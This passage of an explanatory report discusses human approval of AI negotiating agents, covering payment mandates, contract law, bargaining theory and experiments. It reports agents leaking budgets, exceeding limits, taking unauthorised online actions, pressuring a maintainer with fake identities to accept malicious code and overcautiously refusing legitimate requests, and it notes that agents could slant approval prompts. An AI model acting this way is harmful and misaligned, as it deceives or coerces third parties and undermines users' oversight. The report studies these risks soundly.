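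Version 0.2 keeps the price ceiling further from the merchant by putting it in the open Payment Mandate, which goes to the credential provider, the card network and the processor. The merchant receives the Checkout Mandate, which lists acceptable products and shops but no prices. The merchant also now signs a checkout at a definite price before it receives any mandate.

This protection has gaps. One company may play several roles, and Google gives the examples of a merchant that is also the credential provider and a merchant that runs its own payment processing. Such a company would receive the ceiling in one role and set prices in another. The price of the current purchase would already be fixed, because the merchant has signed it, but the company could reject that checkout and offer a more expensive one, or save the ceiling for the user's next visit. Google also notes that companies may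 share mandates under agreements outside AP2.

A bigger gap is that nothing in AP2 stops the agent from telling the seller the ceiling, which it knows because it writes the mandate. One of the buying agents in Anthropic's Project Deal disclosed its ceiling in its opening post.

OpenAI's rules on sensitive data might prevent an agent from telling a seller the user's budget without permission. They cover "financial information", so the agent would have to ask first. Most people would notice the mistake if they saw a prompt like "Tell the seller you can pay up to $400". The user can also consent in advance, but only to a specific use, and telling the agent about the budget is not consent to tell the seller. But it is unclear whether a budget for one bicycle counts as financial information the way a salary or bank balance does.

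OpenAI tested ChatGPT agent by hand on eight tasks with a high risk of sharing sensitive data by mistake, and it passed all eight. The sample is so small that an agent that failed 31% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of passing every task, if the tasks were independent. OpenAI did not describe the tasks, so it is unclear whether any involved a price.

A user who expects the ceiling to leak could sign a lower one. Suppose the seller's minimum is equally likely to be anywhere from $280 to $400, and a seller who learns the ceiling always gets that price. With a ceiling of $400, the user always gets a bicycle but gains nothing. With a ceiling of $340, half of the sellers refuse and the user saves $60 with the other half, an average gain of $30. The average gain is also $30 if the ceiling stays secret at $400 and the two sides split the difference between it and the seller's minimum.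 A lower ceiling can therefore make up for a leak in average gain, but the user loses half the deals.

### Agreements made before the payment prompt

Suppose a user's agent offers $300 for a bicycle on Tuesday and the seller replies, "Deal, come on Saturday." On Saturday the app asks the user to approve the $300 payment. The user can refuse and keep the money, but may already have a contract to buy the bicycle.

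American law on this point comes from the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), a model law for the states. Every state except New York has adopted it, as has the District of Columbia, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. The Massachusetts rule that software agents can form a contract nobody has reviewed comes from Section 14. That section also has a rule for deals between a program and a person, which fits a private seller and appears in the West Virginia Legislature's *Automated transaction*. The federal E-SIGN Act prevents courts from rejecting a contract only because an electronic agent helped to make it, as long as the agent's action is legally attributable to the person it would bind.

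Section 14 allows a contract to be formed in this way. Whether the messages about the bicycle form a contract depends on the ordinary law of offer and acceptance, and on whether the agent's actions count as the user's. In their comments, the 1999 act's drafters described an electronic agent as a tool whose user is responsible for the results. They also foresaw programs that could act autonomously, and suggested that courts could read the definition of an electronic agent to include them.

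In the Tuesday exchange, the agent made an offer, and any contract formed when the seller wrote "Deal." A rule requiring the agent to ask before accepting a price would not have given the user a say, because the agent never accepted one. The agent needed to ask before making the offer, as OpenAI's rule on messages requires. An approval step on the payment tool would have come four days too late.

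A user whose agent agrees to buy a used bicycle usually risks little money by backing out. Under American sales law, the seller can generally resell the goods and claim the difference in price plus costs. A seller who had agreed to $300 for the bicycle and then sold it for $280 could claim $20 plus the cost of a new advertisement. If the agent had agreed to pay $9,000 for a car that later sold for $8,200, the claim would be $800 plus costs.

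The sequence is better at shops that use AP2, because the user must approve the purchase, on the spot or in advance, before it is complete. This works only if the agent and the shop make their deal through the checkout. If the shop's chat assistant has already agreed a price with the agent in writing, the shop might argue that the contract was formed then.

Section 10 of the 1999 act lets an individual avoid the effect of an error they made when dealing with someone else's electronic agent, if that agent gave them no chance to prevent or correct it. The individual must report the error promptly, return whatever they received and not have benefited from it. The section was not written for mistakes made by a user's own agent.

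In the bicycle deal, that person is the seller. If the seller types $30 instead of $300 and the buyer's agent instantly agrees, the seller may be able to cancel. An agent that replied "You wrote $30, is that right?" would give the seller a chance to correct the price, making the deal harder to undo. If the buyer's agent types $3,000 instead of $300, no individual has made the error and the seller is a person rather than an electronic agent, so the user would have to rely on the general law of mistake.

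Another part of section 10 might help users of AP2. If two parties agree on a security procedure for detecting changes or errors, and only one follows it, that party can avoid the effect of a change that the procedure would have caught. AP2's comparison of hashes could count as such a procedure. If a user signed for $300 but the shop received an order for $340 and skipped the comparison, the user would have an argument for refusing the higher price.

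Under UNCITRAL's 2024 model law, the other party can't rely on an automated system's action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew that or should have known. An offer of $3,000 for a bicycle advertised at $420 would probably not bind the user, because the seller could see that something had gone wrong. The rule would not cover an offer of $390, since the seller would have no reason to think that the user had hoped to pay less.

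## What approval would do in a negotiation

A user who wants a say before the agent makes an offer that could bind them can approve every message the agent sends to a seller, approve only the final terms, or set limits in advance and approve exceptions. These designs differ in how often they interrupt the user. They also affect how hard the agent can bargain, because a seller who knows when the agent needs the user's approval can use that knowledge.

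### 120 prompts, one prompt or a few

Suppose the agent negotiates with 20 people selling suitable bicycles and sends each of them six messages. If the user has to approve every message, they get 120 prompts. At the 16 to 33 seconds per decision that Hossain and colleagues measured, answering them would take between half an hour and just over an hour, and approval fatigue would probably set in long before the end. If the user takes two hours on average to notice a prompt, each seller would wait a total of 12 hours for the agent's six messages. In return, the user would see every disclosure, promise and threat before a seller does.

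Ratification is a person's approval of terms that an agent has provisionally agreed to. The agent bargains with all 20 sellers and brings the user its best deal, so a user who accepts it answers only one prompt. The agent has to tell sellers from the start that no price is final until the user agrees, or a casual "Deal" may form a contract. The user also sees only the result, so a prompt that reads "56 cm road bicycle, $390, collect on Saturday" doesn't reveal that the agent told the seller about the $400 budget.

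If the user sets limits in advance, the agent bargains alone until it reaches one. *Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) calls the set of actions an agent may take alone a "delegation envelope". The agent asks for approval at the envelope's boundary. If an action falls outside the envelope, the agent stops or hands the matter to a person. The paper compares this to how institutions approve rules instead of every action.

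Software often can't be certain whether an action is inside the envelope, so the paper also gives a version based on probability. The agent may take action *a* without asking if

Pr(*a* meets every requirement) ≥ α(*R*(*a*)),

where *R*(*a*) is the severity of the action and the threshold α never falls as severity rises. The requirements cover the meaning of the instruction, the evidence, the procedure and the institution's rules. Suppose a deployer sets the threshold at 0.8 for a counteroffer and 0.99 for a message that mentions consequences for the seller. An agent that is 90% sure it is following the user's wishes sends the counteroffer but asks about the warning. The formula is only as good as the estimate, and an agent that has misunderstood its instructions may be 99% sure of the wrong thing.

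For the bicycle, the user might let the agent offer up to $300 and promise to collect on any day this week, but forbid it to mention the budget or threaten anyone. If four of the 20 sellers hold out for more than $300 and the agent asks about each, the user gives five approvals, including the one at the start.

| Design | Approvals for 20 sellers and six rounds | When the user learns that the agent wants to disclose the budget or make a threat |
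|---|---|---|
| Approve every message | 120 | Before the seller reads it |
| Ratify the final terms | One for each provisional deal the agent brings back | Perhaps never |
| Set limits and approve exceptions | One at the start and one for each exception | Before the seller reads it, if the software recognises the exception |

### An agent who can't pay a cent more

Having little authority can help a negotiator, as the economist Thomas Schelling explained in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956). He considers a buyer who would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants it for $16,000. Saying "I won't pay more than $16,000" achieves little, because the seller knows that the buyer would rather pay $17,000 than lose the house.

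The buyer can make the statement true. They could place an enforceable bet with a third party and forfeit $5,000 if they pay more than $16,000 for the house. Paying $17,000 would then cost them $22,000, which is more than the house is worth to them. They could also bargain through an agent whose board of directors has authorised $16,000 "but not a cent more" and can't meet again for several months. The seller can then only accept the offer or refuse it, and is better off accepting.

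The same reasoning applies to the bicycle, which is worth $400 to the user and which the seller would sell for $280. If the seller knows that the agent can't go above $300 and that nobody can raise this limit before Sunday, the seller gains $20 by agreeing to $300 and nothing by refusing. The user gains $100, compared with $60 if the two sides split the difference. A limit strengthens the agent in this way only if it is below the user's reservation price.

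Schelling attaches other conditions. The seller has to see the limit and believe it, or the buyer gives up flexibility for nothing. The seller may also commit first, for example by telling the agent that a co-owner has forbidden any price below $360. And the buyer may set the limit too low. If the seller's minimum were $310, a fixed limit of $300 would prevent a deal worth up to $90 to the user.

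Software could make a limit easier to believe. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) proposes a framework that lets third parties check automatically whether an agent has authority to act, and under what conditions. A signed limit of $300 is better evidence than a message saying "$300 is all I have", but it proves only what the limit is today. In the house example the board can't meet again in time, whereas a user with a wallet app can sign a new limit of $350 in seconds. To prevent this, a wallet would have to let users lock a limit until a chosen date, and users who did so couldn't correct a mistake before then.

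### "I could never get it accepted at home"

The political scientist Robert Putnam applied Schelling's idea to negotiators who need someone else's approval afterwards. *Diplomacy and domestic politics* (Putnam, 1988) describes international negotiation as a game on two levels. Negotiators first reach a tentative agreement, and then each side's constituents, such as a parliament, accept or reject it, but can't amend it without reopening the negotiation. Putnam calls the set of agreements that a side's constituents would accept that side's "win-set".

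A small win-set gives the negotiator an excuse for refusing, since "I could never get it accepted at home" is hard to argue with. During the Panama Canal negotiations, the US Secretary of State warned the Panamanians several times that at least 67 senators would have to accept the treaty. But a small win-set also makes failure more likely, because a deal has to be acceptable to both sides. Before the Falklands war, British and Argentine negotiators reached several tentative agreements, and one government or the other rejected them for domestic reasons.

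Putnam uses the term "involuntary defection" for cases where a negotiator makes a promise in good faith and then can't get it approved. Sellers would experience this with shopping agents. A seller who agrees on $300 and then hears that the user has changed their mind has wasted a week, and may ignore the next agent that says its price is subject to approval. Putnam notes that opponents sometimes demand that a negotiator secure "negotiating room" at home before talks begin. The bicycle seller could ask whether the user has already approved $350, and a truthful answer would reveal something about the user's limit.

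The argument only partly applies to a person buying a bicycle. Panama had reason to fear a rejection because senators may not want what the president wants, but the user and the agent are supposed to want the same thing. If the agent brings back a deal at $390 and the alternative is no bicycle, the user is $10 better off approving it. Putnam quotes a member of Congress who supported a flawed tax bill for the same reason, since the alternative was "the death of tax reform". A seller who understands this will expect the user to approve any price up to $400.

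A user whose agent is also talking to 19 other sellers can turn down a bicycle at $390 because one of them may accept $320. This makes the excuse "my user won't approve that" believable, but most of its force comes from the other sellers, and the agent would have that leverage without an approval step.

### Ways round a limit

When an agent says "I can't go above $300 without asking", the seller learns that the user could approve a higher price, and the obvious response is to tell the agent to ask. If every refusal sends the user a prompt, the seller risks little by holding out. Letting the user approve exceptions therefore saves some deals that a fixed limit would prevent, but it gives up much of the bargaining strength that Schelling described.

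Schelling also lists ways to loosen a commitment. The seller can offer to pay the third party who holds the buyer's bet to release the buyer. This shows that a limit is weak if the opponent can reach the person who set it. In the bicycle sale, the seller might message the user. The seller can also add items to the negotiation, for example by agreeing to $300 for the bicycle and then asking $60 for the lights and lock. A cap on the total payment would stop this, but a cap on the price of the bicycle would not.

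A large shop may deal with thousands of agents that run on the same app, so it could learn the app's default settings. If the default is to ask for approval at three-quarters of the budget, a shop that notices an agent stopping at $300 can work out that the budget is $400. Deployers could avoid this by letting users choose the fraction or by varying it at random.

Limited authority can also protect the user from threats. Schelling mentions trucks with signs saying "Alarm and lock system not subject to the driver's control", so that robbers know they would gain nothing by threatening the driver. Likewise, a seller has no reason to threaten an agent that can't raise its limit. But if the software forwards threats to the user as exceptions, they reach the one person who can give in. A user might do better with an agent that drops any seller who makes a threat and reports the threat later.

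### What AI negotiators have done

Schelling and Putnam assume that negotiators defend their limits and look for the best deal. Researchers have since tested AI agents at bargaining, usually with no one approving the agents' decisions, and the results show which problems a human approver would have to catch.

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu and colleagues had nine models play both buyer and seller for 50 products. The buyers' budgets ranged from 20% above the retail price to 20% below the seller's wholesale cost. GPT-4o-mini agreed to a price above its budget in 0.36% of negotiations, the lowest rate, and the small model Qwen2.5-7B did so in 11.76%, the highest. OpenAI's o3, the strongest negotiator overall, did so in 2.73%. No model exceeded a budget that was at or above the retail price. A spending limit in ordinary code would have stopped all these payments, with no need for human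 approval.

Some agents with generous budgets paid more than the retail price, often after the seller asked for the budget early on and the agent revealed it. A ratification prompt could catch this if it showed the retail price next to the agreed one. It would help less when the user's agent negotiates poorly. When the weaker models bought from DeepSeek-R1, they paid about 1% to 2% more than DeepSeek-R1 did as the buyer. On a $9,000 car, 2% is $180, which few users would notice from the final price.

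Buyers with lower budgets also won larger discounts, with a gap of nearly nine percentage points between the best and worst budget levels. Part of the gap is arithmetic, because an agent whose budget is 10% below the retail price can't make a valid deal without a discount of at least 10%. The rest may come from agents bargaining less hard once an offer is within budget. The gap is therefore weaker evidence for setting a low limit than its size suggests.

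Nobody approved the deals in Anthropic's Project Deal either, but the participants judged the results afterwards, which is similar to ratification. In two of the market's four runs, each participant had an even chance of getting an agent based on Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's best model, or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. The average price was about $20, and for the same item, Opus agents paid $2.45 less than Haiku agents as buyers and got $2.68 more as sellers. The same broken folding bicycle, with the same buyer and seller, sold for $65 when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku did.

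The participants didn't notice. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated deals by Opus agents 4.05 on average and deals by Haiku agents 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed run and Opus in the other, 11 preferred the results of their Haiku run. The market was a friendly one among colleagues who had each received $100 to spend, and strangers spending their own money might look more closely. But a person who approves a finished deal sees only a price with nothing to compare it to, as the participants did.

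Anthropic also found no significant effect of aggressive instructions on prices once it had accounted for what people asked for their goods. One participant, for example, had told the agent to "negotiate hard and lowball at first". A user who sets limits in advance may therefore get more from a price ceiling than from telling the agent to be tough.

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues at Microsoft, 2025) simulated a market in which AI agents represented up to 100 customers and 300 businesses. A customer might want a particular dish from a restaurant with outdoor seating. The customer's agent searched, questioned businesses, received offers and paid. The customers were simulated, so no person approved a purchase.

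Every model that Bansal and colleagues tested strongly favoured the first offer it received, so replying quickly gave businesses a 10- to 30-fold advantage over offering better quality. When the agents received 100 search results instead of three, customers' welfare, measured as the value of what they got minus the price they paid, fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Newer models may choose better. With 20 bicycle sellers, an agent like these might accept whoever answered first, and the user would see a suitable bicycle at an acceptable price but not the other offers. A ratification prompt would be more useful if it had to show the two or three best competing offers.

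People did approve moves in *Choose Your Agent*, an experiment by Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026). In groups of three, 243 participants traded coloured chips that had different private values for each player. On each turn, one player proposed a swap, such as seven red chips for three green, and the other two accepted or declined. Each person played three games, each with a different kind of help from an AI based on Gemini 2.5 Flash, and could ignore the AI on any turn.

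| AI's role | Who decided on a move | Change in the group's gains | Participants who preferred it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisor | The AI proposed, and the person accepted or edited | +0.006 | 44.0% |
| Coach | The person proposed, the AI commented, and the person decided | +0.026 | 15.2% |
| Delegate | The AI moved, and the person could not veto it | +0.084 | 19.3% |

The Advisor is close to a design in which the user approves every message. It was the most popular choice, while 21.4% of participants preferred no AI. But it brought almost no gain over earlier all-human games, in which groups reached 0.537 of the largest total possible. Only the Delegate seemed to help, and that result is uncertain because its p-value rose from 0.033 to 0.10 after correction for testing three kinds of help.

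Zhu, Thain and colleagues attribute the difference to a "human filter", meaning that people changed or ignored the AI's proposals and fell back on cautious trades. Their data only partly support this. Accepted trades that began with the AI's help created about as much joint gain in Advisor games (3.20) as in Delegate games (3.29). The gap was larger for trades people proposed by themselves, which created 2.68 in Advisor games and 3.11 in Delegate games. The researchers think the delegates' good offers raised the standard for everybody.

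The game also left out the main reason for approval, which is that an AI may misread a detail such as a bicycle's frame size or overlook a wish the user never stated. The chips had fixed values, so neither could happen. The game rewarded players for finding swaps that helped both sides, whereas two people haggling over one bicycle are mostly dividing a fixed sum. Each player had 60 seconds to propose a swap, and the AI used about 11 of them, so approvers had to hurry.

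As a compromise, Zhu, Thain and colleagues suggest a veto window, in which the agent announces a move and makes it unless the user objects in time. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (2026), a research review, also reports proposals to combine limited delegation with vetoes. A veto window would let the 120 bicycle messages go out without any reply from the user. But silence would count as consent, so if the user were asleep, every move would go ahead.

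The same review describes a test of instructions that kept an assistant sticking to its user's brief and private limits when the other side applied pressure. However, an assistant that protects private information firmly may also refuse legitimate requests. An agent buying a bicycle might keep the $400 secret but also refuse to tell the seller which day the user can collect it.

### Pressure on a software maintainer

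An agent can pressure a person even when no money is exchanged. In August 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that it had run a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running with its protections against cyber misuse switched off, took the other two.

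In the worst incident, an agent tried to slip malicious code into an open-source project, whose code anybody can read and propose changes to. A maintainer, who may be a volunteer or an employee, decides which changes to accept. The agent created fake online identities to pressure the maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer noticed and refused.

Spending limits and signed mandates would not have applied, since the agent was not buying anything. A rule that a person must approve each message to a third party would have covered the fake accounts' messages, if the agent or its software had followed it. The case also shows why an approver can become a target. The agent needed only the maintainer's approval to reach its goal, so it tried to sway the maintainer. A shopping agent that needs its user's approval could, in a milder way, write prompts that make a deal sound better or more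 urgent than it is.

The results show that capable models can invent pressure tactics nobody asked for. The institute had given the agents a cybersecurity challenge, so the results don't measure how often a shopping agent would threaten a seller.

### Whether a seller believes a threat

Suppose a seller wants $360 for a bicycle, and an agent threatens to report it as stolen unless the price drops to $300. Carrying out the threat would gain the user nothing, and a false report could get them into trouble. Schelling's analysis of threats starts from this problem. The speaker benefits if the other side believes the threat, but has no reason to carry it out if it fails. So the speaker needs some way to commit to it.

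If *p* is the chance that the agent carries out the threat, *H* is the harm to the seller and *C* is the cost of giving in, a seller who cares only about money gives in when

*p* × *H* > *C*.

If giving in costs the seller $60 and a report would cost it $200 in delay and lost sales, the seller gives in when the probability *p* that the report is filed is above 30%. Software that files the report automatically might make *p* 90%, for an expected loss of $180. If a person has to approve the report after the seller refuses, and only one user in ten would, the expected loss is $20. The seller can then ignore the threat, so the agent has little to gain by making it.

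Requiring approval before the agent sends a threat stops the threats that users reject. But if the seller knows that a person has read and approved the message, the remaining threats may become more believable, because somebody has decided to make them. A rule meant to weaken threats would therefore need to require approval for carrying them out as well as for sending them.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a report from the Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research on cooperation between AI systems, explains that the ability to make credible commitments can help parties trust each other but also makes credible threats and extortion possible. A commitment may be credible only to the extent that a person can't intervene, so parties who want others to believe them have a reason to hand decisions to AI agents. The report warns that this could be disastrous if a threat rests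 on a mistake. Because a sign-off rule lets a person intervene, the people most interested in making threats would be the least willing to adopt one voluntarily.

### Proposals for dealing with threats

Researchers who study conflict between AI systems have mostly worked on remedies other than human approval. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) tests a way to make threats less harmful. The user gives the agent an extra goal that the user doesn't care about, and the agent responds to threats against it as it would to threats against something the user does care about. For example, if a seller's agent might threaten to post false complaints about the user's marketplace account, the user could have their own agent treat complaints about a second, unused account as equally bad. The seller's agent can then get the same concession by threatening the unused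 account, and if bargaining fails and it posts the complaints, the user loses nothing. The seller's agent needs some reason to choose the unused account, such as a smaller risk of punishment.

The paper tests four ways to make a language model respond like this. Additional training and a three-step procedure that the model follows before answering worked about equally well.

Requiring the user's approval for each concession could undo the benefit, because the user would see that the threatened account doesn't matter and refuse. The seller's agent would then learn to threaten the account that does matter. To keep the benefit, the user would have to approve the policy in advance and stay out of individual cases.

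Surrogate goals are an example of a safe Pareto improvement, a change to how agents bargain that leaves every party better off whatever their original strategies. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies how to prevent catastrophic conflict between AI systems, warns in its research agenda on these improvements that AIs "or humans in the loop" might lock in commitments incompatible with such changes. On this view, a person who approves bargaining moves can cause a conflict as well as prevent one.

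### Arguments for and against sign-off on threats

The main argument for requiring a person's approval is that people bear the consequences and the agent does not. The seller may lose a sale or their reputation, and the user may lose a marketplace account or face a legal claim.

Approval also slows escalation between agents, which can exchange dozens of messages in minutes. In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, some buyer agents kept pressing for a lower price after the seller had stated a firm minimum, until they reached the 30-round limit. The weaker models did this most, especially on low budgets. An approval prompt at the first threat would give the user time to walk away.

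A person can also tell a fair warning from extortion more reliably than a list of forbidden words can. For example, a buyer is entitled to threaten, "I'll dispute the charge if the frame turns out to be cracked." A ban on all threats would block that message, but with approval the user can send it.

However, approval protects sellers from threats only if users are more restrained than their agents. People make threats too, and Schelling drew his examples from unions, governments and drivers. A user who is angry with a seller may approve a message that a cautious model would have declined to write.

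Approval causes less delay if the software asks only about threats. If a second model wrongly flags 2% of harmless messages, the user would get two or three unnecessary prompts over 120 messages, instead of 120. But the user could lose a seller who has another buyer waiting during any one of those prompts, and gets no protection from threats that the second model misses. The rule also doesn't affect sellers' agents whose deployers haven't adopted it.

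The hardest objection is that approval can leave responsibility unclear. If the agent writes a threat and the user taps "Approve", the deployer can say that the user chose to send it, and the user can say that the agent proposed it without mentioning that it might be unlawful. A deployer could avoid this by not letting agents draft threats, so that a user who wants to threaten a seller has to write and send the message personally. Under OpenAI's mid-2026 guide, the user similarly has to perform the last step of a password change.
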